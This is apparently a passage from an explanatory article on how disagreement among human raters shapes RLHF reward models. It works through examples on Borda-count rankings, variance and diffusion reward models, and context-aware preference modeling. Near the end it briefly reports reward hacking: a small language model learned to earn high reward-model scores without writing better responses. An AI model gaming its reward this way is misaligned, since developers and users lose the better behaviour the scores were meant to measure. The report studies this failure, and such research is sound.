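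Filtering raters by whether they repeat their own choices is safer, since a lone dissenter who gives the same answer a week later would stay in the data. It could still remove some views more than others if raters with less common opinions are also less certain of them. A developer can check for this by comparing the verdicts before filtering, after filtering, and after removing the same number of raters at random instead.

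## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

After deciding which raters and comparisons to keep, a developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a numerical score. The developer then has the language model write many responses, scores them, and adjusts the language model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters' choices affect the language model only through the scores.

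### One score per response

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

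−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is 0.13 if the chosen response is ahead by 2 and 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A. The average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.6, which is a reward gap of 0.41. If the developer first merges the votes into a majority label, every training example favours A, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on vote shares had smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels.

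But a 60–40 vote produces the same gap whether raters were divided between two readings or all leaned slightly towards A. The reading is also missing from the reward model's input, which contains only the request and the response.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the rater is and how they understood the instructions.

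### How the other responses affect the ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model's scores converge to values that rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. They assume a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores.

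Suppose raters compare three responses to the request "Summarise this report": a single sentence (A), a paragraph (B) and a full page (C). 60% of the raters think the user wants the gist at a glance, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% think the summary has to replace the report, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
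| A (sentence) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (paragraph) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (page) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although A beats both B and C head to head. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response against itself as half a win, which changes the averages to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 but not the order.) *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among the known weaknesses of Borda count. B is a defensible winner, since every rater ranks it first or second, but no rater holds the learned order of B, A, C.

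The winner also depends on the other responses. Without the full page, A wins by 60 to 40. If the developer keeps the full page and adds a second one-sentence summary that everyone finds slightly worse than A, A's average rises to 0.73 and B's falls to 0.6, so A wins again. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the language model tends to produce long or short drafts, even if the raters and their readings are the same.

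Merging the votes first also changes the result. If three new raters vote on each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority label, A beats B 65% of the time, but B has the higher average, 0.68 to A's 0.65. With five raters, A comes first, with an average of 0.68 to B's 0.66.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who want a single sentence falsely ranked the paragraph last, the paragraph's average would fall to 0.4 and the single sentence would win.

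Lin and Brown (2026) proved in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that once one hidden context supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking matches that context entirely. For the three summaries, their formula puts the threshold at two thirds. If 70% of raters wanted the gist, the scores would rank the summaries A, B, C, as if the other 30% had never taken part. Lin and Brown also trained a reward model for simulated robots on data in which the majority contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. The model gave too much reward to the movements the majority wanted, but it still scored unsafe movements below safe ones because everyone had agreed about those.

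Comparisons also leave out how much a response matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information makes each of these users, 80% of the total, one unit worse off and each of the other 20% twenty units better off. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average, but a response that included it would lose the comparison by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context causes the same random variation in the value of every response. Ranking by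 average benefit isn't always safer, since it gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences.

### Why a richer reward model doesn't solve this

A reward model that captures more detail about each response may not fit the raters better. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why by splitting a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from the model's internal representation failing to distinguish different responses. The other comes from raters' combined preferences that no single set of scores can fit.

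In their example, two thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can match all three preferences, because if the first response scores above the second and the second above the third, the first must also score above the third. A representation too coarse to distinguish the first response from the third hides part of this conflict, while a finer one exposes all of it.

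The three summaries show that the problem can occur even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, yet the Bradley–Terry scores with the lowest loss put B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C. These scores imply that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both.

Dong and colleagues tested their result on ratings of jokes and sushi and on chatbot comparisons. The total avoidable loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Limited data may be part of the reason. A model can ignore the extra detail in a finer representation, so the lowest loss it could reach shouldn't be higher. In their three-response example, the coarse and fine representations do equally well. With either one, the model can do no better than give all three responses the same score, because the missing information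 is about the raters rather than the responses.

### Score gaps on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller score gaps when raters disagree. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024. Some used the Bradley–Terry formula, and others used regression to predict the helpfulness scores given by HelpSteer2's raters. They trained each kind once on merged labels and once on every rater's label, then tested it on 500 new pairs from the same collection.

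The Bradley–Terry model trained on merged labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79% on MultiPref pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and about the same on pairs where raters diverged. Training on every rater's label lowered the 79% to 67%, but the average was still about the same for both kinds of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then used a small gap as a sign that raters had strongly preferred opposite responses. They measured how well this worked with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect sign scores 1. Their own single-score models scored 0.44 to 0.49. Two much larger published models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nemotron with 70 billion, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Scores below 0.5 mean that the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on contested pairs.

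Even if the gap between two responses' scores reliably shrank when raters disagreed, a small gap would be an imperfect sign of disagreement, because responses that everyone finds equally good should also have similar scores. Reward models also handle ties poorly. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, the same Bradley–Terry model still gave one response an average win probability of 66%. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this oversensitivity. It notes that the top reward models agree with the recorded preferences on 94% of one standard test and 84% of its successor, which doesn't show whether they score equally good responses equally.

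### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to predict how scores vary between raters. The mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a bell curve of scores instead of a single number. The difference between two responses' scores also follows a bell curve, and the size of that difference determines the vote. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

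Suppose A's average score is 1 point above B's. The standard deviation of the difference determines how many raters should vote each way:

| Predicted vote | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A significantly better | 16% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 68% | 20% |
| Tie | 16% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 0% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 11% |

Training brings these predicted shares closer to the raters' actual votes. It also accounts for people's tendency to give similar responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues identify contested pairs by looking for a small difference between the averages and large standard deviations. This method reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted raters' choices as accurately as the single-score models.

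Their classification model, which they also used to find divisive requests in WildBench, learns to predict what share of HelpSteer2's raters will give a response each score. It had the best AUROC, 0.65, so it does better than guessing but is too unreliable to decide automatically which pairs to discard.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier mean-and-variance model learns only from which response won. When Zhang and colleagues trained it, its AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57, and it correctly predicted only 53% and 57% of individual choices, compared with 66% and 68% for the newer version. Fang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such a model to do poorly. Multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the predicted winners, so wins and losses alone can't determine the scale. The newer version's fixed boundaries for slight and significant preferences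 presumably help because they set that scale.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two coarse quality labels to each response, one for whether it exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds an upper threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 50% chance of exceeding the upper one must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of exceeding the lower threshold is 98% instead, with the same chance of exceeding the upper one, the standard deviation must be 0.5.

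They tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other collections. Without the extra labels, the mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley–Terry. With labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench, the older of the two tests above. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it was 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. The labels also add another model's judgement of quality, which could account for much of the gain on RewardBench. Because the labels come from a model, the standard deviations they help determine may not measure disagreement between people.

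A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly represents raters who split into two opposed groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores that can cluster around several values.

Wang and colleagues compared these samples with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that always predicts the overall spread of ratings. For correctness, the model beat this baseline on Wasserstein distance but did slightly worse on the other two measures.

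The newest model's predicted scores formed several separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. The second group is more than twice as large, so a developer who used separate clusters as a warning of disagreement would flag about 21 responses that raters largely agreed on for every 15 that divided them. The clusters are therefore related to human disagreement, but using them to detect it still produces many false alarms.

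### Using the spread to choose a response

A developer can use the predicted spread of scores to penalise responses that some raters would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset where raters had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained on both halves without recording which criterion applied, so the data resembled judgments from a group of raters who understand "better" in two ways.

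They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. Their own model, which predicts the probability of each possible score, did so for 32.1% when they used the average predicted score and 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of the predicted spread. With the lower score, their model predicted which ordinary responses people found helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

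This caution makes sense for harmful content, where a serious objection from a few people should count. It makes less sense for the summaries, where it would favour the paragraph over the single sentence most people want, because nobody ranks the paragraph last. A spread shows that people may object, but not which reading leads them to object.

### What other remedies need to know about raters

Several other remedies exist, and they differ in what the training data must contain:

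| Remedy | Needed in the data | Must someone record the reading? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a spread of scores | Comparisons or ratings, preferably several per item | No |
| Learn several sets of scores | The share of raters who chose each response | No |
| Infer one rater's scores from examples | Which comparisons came from the same person | No |
| Condition on a stated context | The reading or the user's situation, in words | Yes |
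| Drop contested pairs | Several raters' votes on each pair | No |

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning several reward functions, each with its own trained language model. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then functions with 60% of the total weight should score A above B. The three summaries are a favourable case because everyone prefers B to C, so only one mixture of rankings fits the percentages: 60% for A, B, C and 40% for B, C, A. The method recovers both groups' rankings without any information about who voted for what. It doesn't reveal why the groups differ, though, so someone still has to decide which language model should answer a given user.

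Another approach is to infer a person's scores from a few of their earlier choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied this with a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved that if the examples show only which response the person chose, the model's predictions for some new raters stay biased even with unlimited examples. Adding the time each choice took removes the bias, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

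The limit may come more from the simplified network than from the choices. Sun and colleagues assume that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with fixed weights on known features of the responses. Under that assumption, ordinary logistic regression could recover the weights from enough varied choices. A more practical difficulty is that past choices predict a person's reading only if it carries over between requests. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "brief" is predictable, but one who took "Summarise this report" one way today may read the next ambiguous request quite differently.

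Knowing who made each choice doesn't help if the method assumes one true score for everyone. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate how reliably different raters choose the response with the higher true score. A negative estimate means that a rater tends to choose the worse response, which they describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the scores followed the majority's reading of the summary request, the 40% with the other reading would look unreliable, just as D and E did under Dawid and Skene's procedure.

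### Writing the reading down

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, make the reading part of the input. Their method first settles on a context, such as "the user has ten seconds to read this", and then scores the responses in that context. They show that the error in the predicted gap between two responses is at most the sum of two parts:

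|error in the gap under the true context| + |predicted gap under the true context − predicted gap under the inferred context|

Suppose response A should score 1 point above response B for a user who wants the gist, and 2 points below B for a user who won't open the report. If the model predicts both gaps perfectly but assumes the wrong user, the error from predicting the preference is 0 and the error from guessing the context is 3. If it assumes the right user, both errors are 0. A more specific context makes the preference easier to predict but is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context could be "the user prefers response A", which already states the preference and is just as hard to guess.

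To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of examples has the same request and the same two responses, but different contexts that reverse which response is preferred. A model that ignores the context can therefore do no better than chance. Existing models benefited from context but did not use it fully. A small model the researchers trained on these examples did better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, both strong models at the time. Real contexts may be harder to use, because the researchers designed these examples to be easy to judge once the context was known.

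Pitis and colleagues also found that 16 to 32 of a person's choices were enough to infer a useful profile, which could replace a written context for many requests. But a general profile helped less than a criterion specific to the request. For ambiguous requests, a developer could ask raters to write down their interpretation before they compare the responses. Pitis and colleagues suggest spending some of the annotation budget on recording context instead of on more rankings. These records would also show whether two raters with opposite votes disagreed about the responses or had interpreted the request differently.

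### Dropping contested pairs

The easiest remedy is to train only on pairs that raters agree about, as HelpSteer2 partly did through filtering. This removes contradictory examples, but the trained reward model still gives every response a score. Its ranking of responses to an ambiguous request then depends on what it learned from other requests, such as a general preference for longer answers.

Keeping only the items on which all raters agree can also leave very little data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on five-point scales for toxicity and other qualities. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 items, so this rule would keep only about 260. Raters are more likely to agree exactly on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale, but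 contested items would still be a large part of the data.

### Effects on the trained language model

Most of this evidence concerns scores, and a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in behaviour. During RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the paragraph scored 0.31 above the sentence. With β at 0.1, a model that used to write both equally often would end up writing about 21 paragraphs for every sentence, although 60% of raters preferred the sentence.

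That calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, and experiments with real language models have not tested its result. Zhang and colleagues did not train a language model with their reward models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues used theirs only to score existing responses.

Fang and colleagues trained a small language model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters. They used several reward models trained on MultiPref and graded the results with a separate, larger reward model. With the reward models trained on majority labels and with the plain mean-and-variance model, quality soon fell as training continued, because the language model learned to earn high scores without writing better responses. Quality didn't fall this way with the version that used quality labels. This suggests that the treatment of disagreement affects the final model, but the grader gave each response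 only one score, so it couldn't show whether the language model served one reading at the expense of another.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately with their diffusion reward model and with two single-score reward models. With the diffusion reward model, it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 with the single-score models, and 2.0 on the harder Arena-Hard v2, compared with 1.3 and 1.0. These gains are small, and both benchmarks measure overall quality.

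Ali and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained seven language models on their toxicity ratings with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They prepared the ratings in five ways, including majority vote, averaging and keeping every rating. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. But some of that benefit may come from having about three times as many examples, because the full data contained 5,475 toxicity ratings and majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 items. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented the raters' different views.

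Older evidence suggests that training reduces the variety of a model's answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports signs that standard training methods may make a model's spread of answers less similar to a population's. But those methods involve more than merging votes, so another part of the training could be the cause.

None of these experiments both recorded how raters interpreted a request and checked which interpretation the trained language model followed. The summary example suggests a way to do this. Researchers could collect ambiguous requests, ask raters how they interpreted each one and which response they preferred, and train two language models on the same raters' comparisons, one with the full-page summaries and one without. If Borda count describes what happens in practice, the first model should tend to write paragraphs and the second single sentences.
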